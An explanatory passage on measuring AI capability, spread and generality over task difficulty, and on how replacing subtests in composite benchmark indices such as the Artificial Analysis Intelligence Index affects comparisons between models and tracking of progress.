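The table shows three imaginary systems on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10. All have the same capability.

| Success rate | Capability | Spread | Generality |
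|---|---|---|---|
| 100% up to difficulty 5, then 0% | 5 | 0 | No upper limit |
| 100% up to 3, 50% from 3 to 7, then 0% | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 50% at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

The last row could describe a program that routes each question to a solver for its type and has perfect solvers for half of the types. It answers some very hard questions and fails some very easy ones. The system in the first row has the same total score but fails only when tasks become too hard for it.

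Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied measures of capability and generality to people, other animals and AI systems. They found that the two can differ within an individual, so a highly specialised system can still have high capability. A composite based only on capability would not show this difference.

The result depends on how researchers define difficulty. If they use human success rates, multiplying large numbers will count as hard and recognising a cup as easy, and a calculator will look extremely specialised. Ranking tasks by how much computation they need may produce a very different order.

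The measure also covers only the tasks in the test. If the programmers in the last row wrote perfect solvers for the remaining question types, the success rate would become 100% at every difficulty, capability would rise to 10 and the spread would fall to 0. The system would then count as completely general, although it would still fail the first question of a new type. Low generality can reveal divide-and-conquer optimisation while some question types remain unsolved, but once all of them are solved, detecting it requires a held-out subtest.

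### When the publisher replaces the subtests

When a publisher replaces a composite's subtests, the new ones can serve as a kind of held-out test. Artificial Analysis regularly replaces subtests in its Intelligence Index. Version 4.0, from January 2026, dropped the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, the AIME mathematics contest and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, on which leading models already scored very high. The top score fell from about 73 to about 50 without any model getting worse.

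By version 5, released in October, only AA-Omniscience remained under the same name. Newer or harder versions had replaced Terminal-Bench, CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam, and most of the other subtests were new to the Index.

If a model led its rivals under the old version and falls well behind them under the new one, version 5, training for the old subtests may explain part of its lead. This comparison is most informative for models that developers finished before the new subtests became known, because a later model's high score on version 5 could also come from preparation. Even for the earlier models, a change of rank isn't conclusive, because the new version may test different abilities. Version 5 gives much more weight than its predecessors to long computer tasks, so a model that is good at answering short questions could fall in rank even if its developers never trained it specifically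 for those questions.

Replacing subtests also makes it harder to follow progress over time. A score of 50 on version 4 doesn't represent the same ability as a score of 50 on version 5, and no simple formula converts one to the other. If one model scored 70 on the old version and 50 on the new, and another scored 60 and 50, then a later model's 50 on the new version could be equivalent to either 60 or 70 on the old.

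The publisher can retest older models on the new subtests, which gives a fair comparison on a single version. But this becomes expensive as the tasks get longer, and it's impossible once a company has withdrawn a model. Epoch AI's index avoids some of these problems by linking old and new tests through models that were tested on both. That works only if developers prepared those models about equally for both. If they had trained them heavily for the old tests but not the new ones, the new tests would look harder than they are, and later models would get too much credit for doing well on them.
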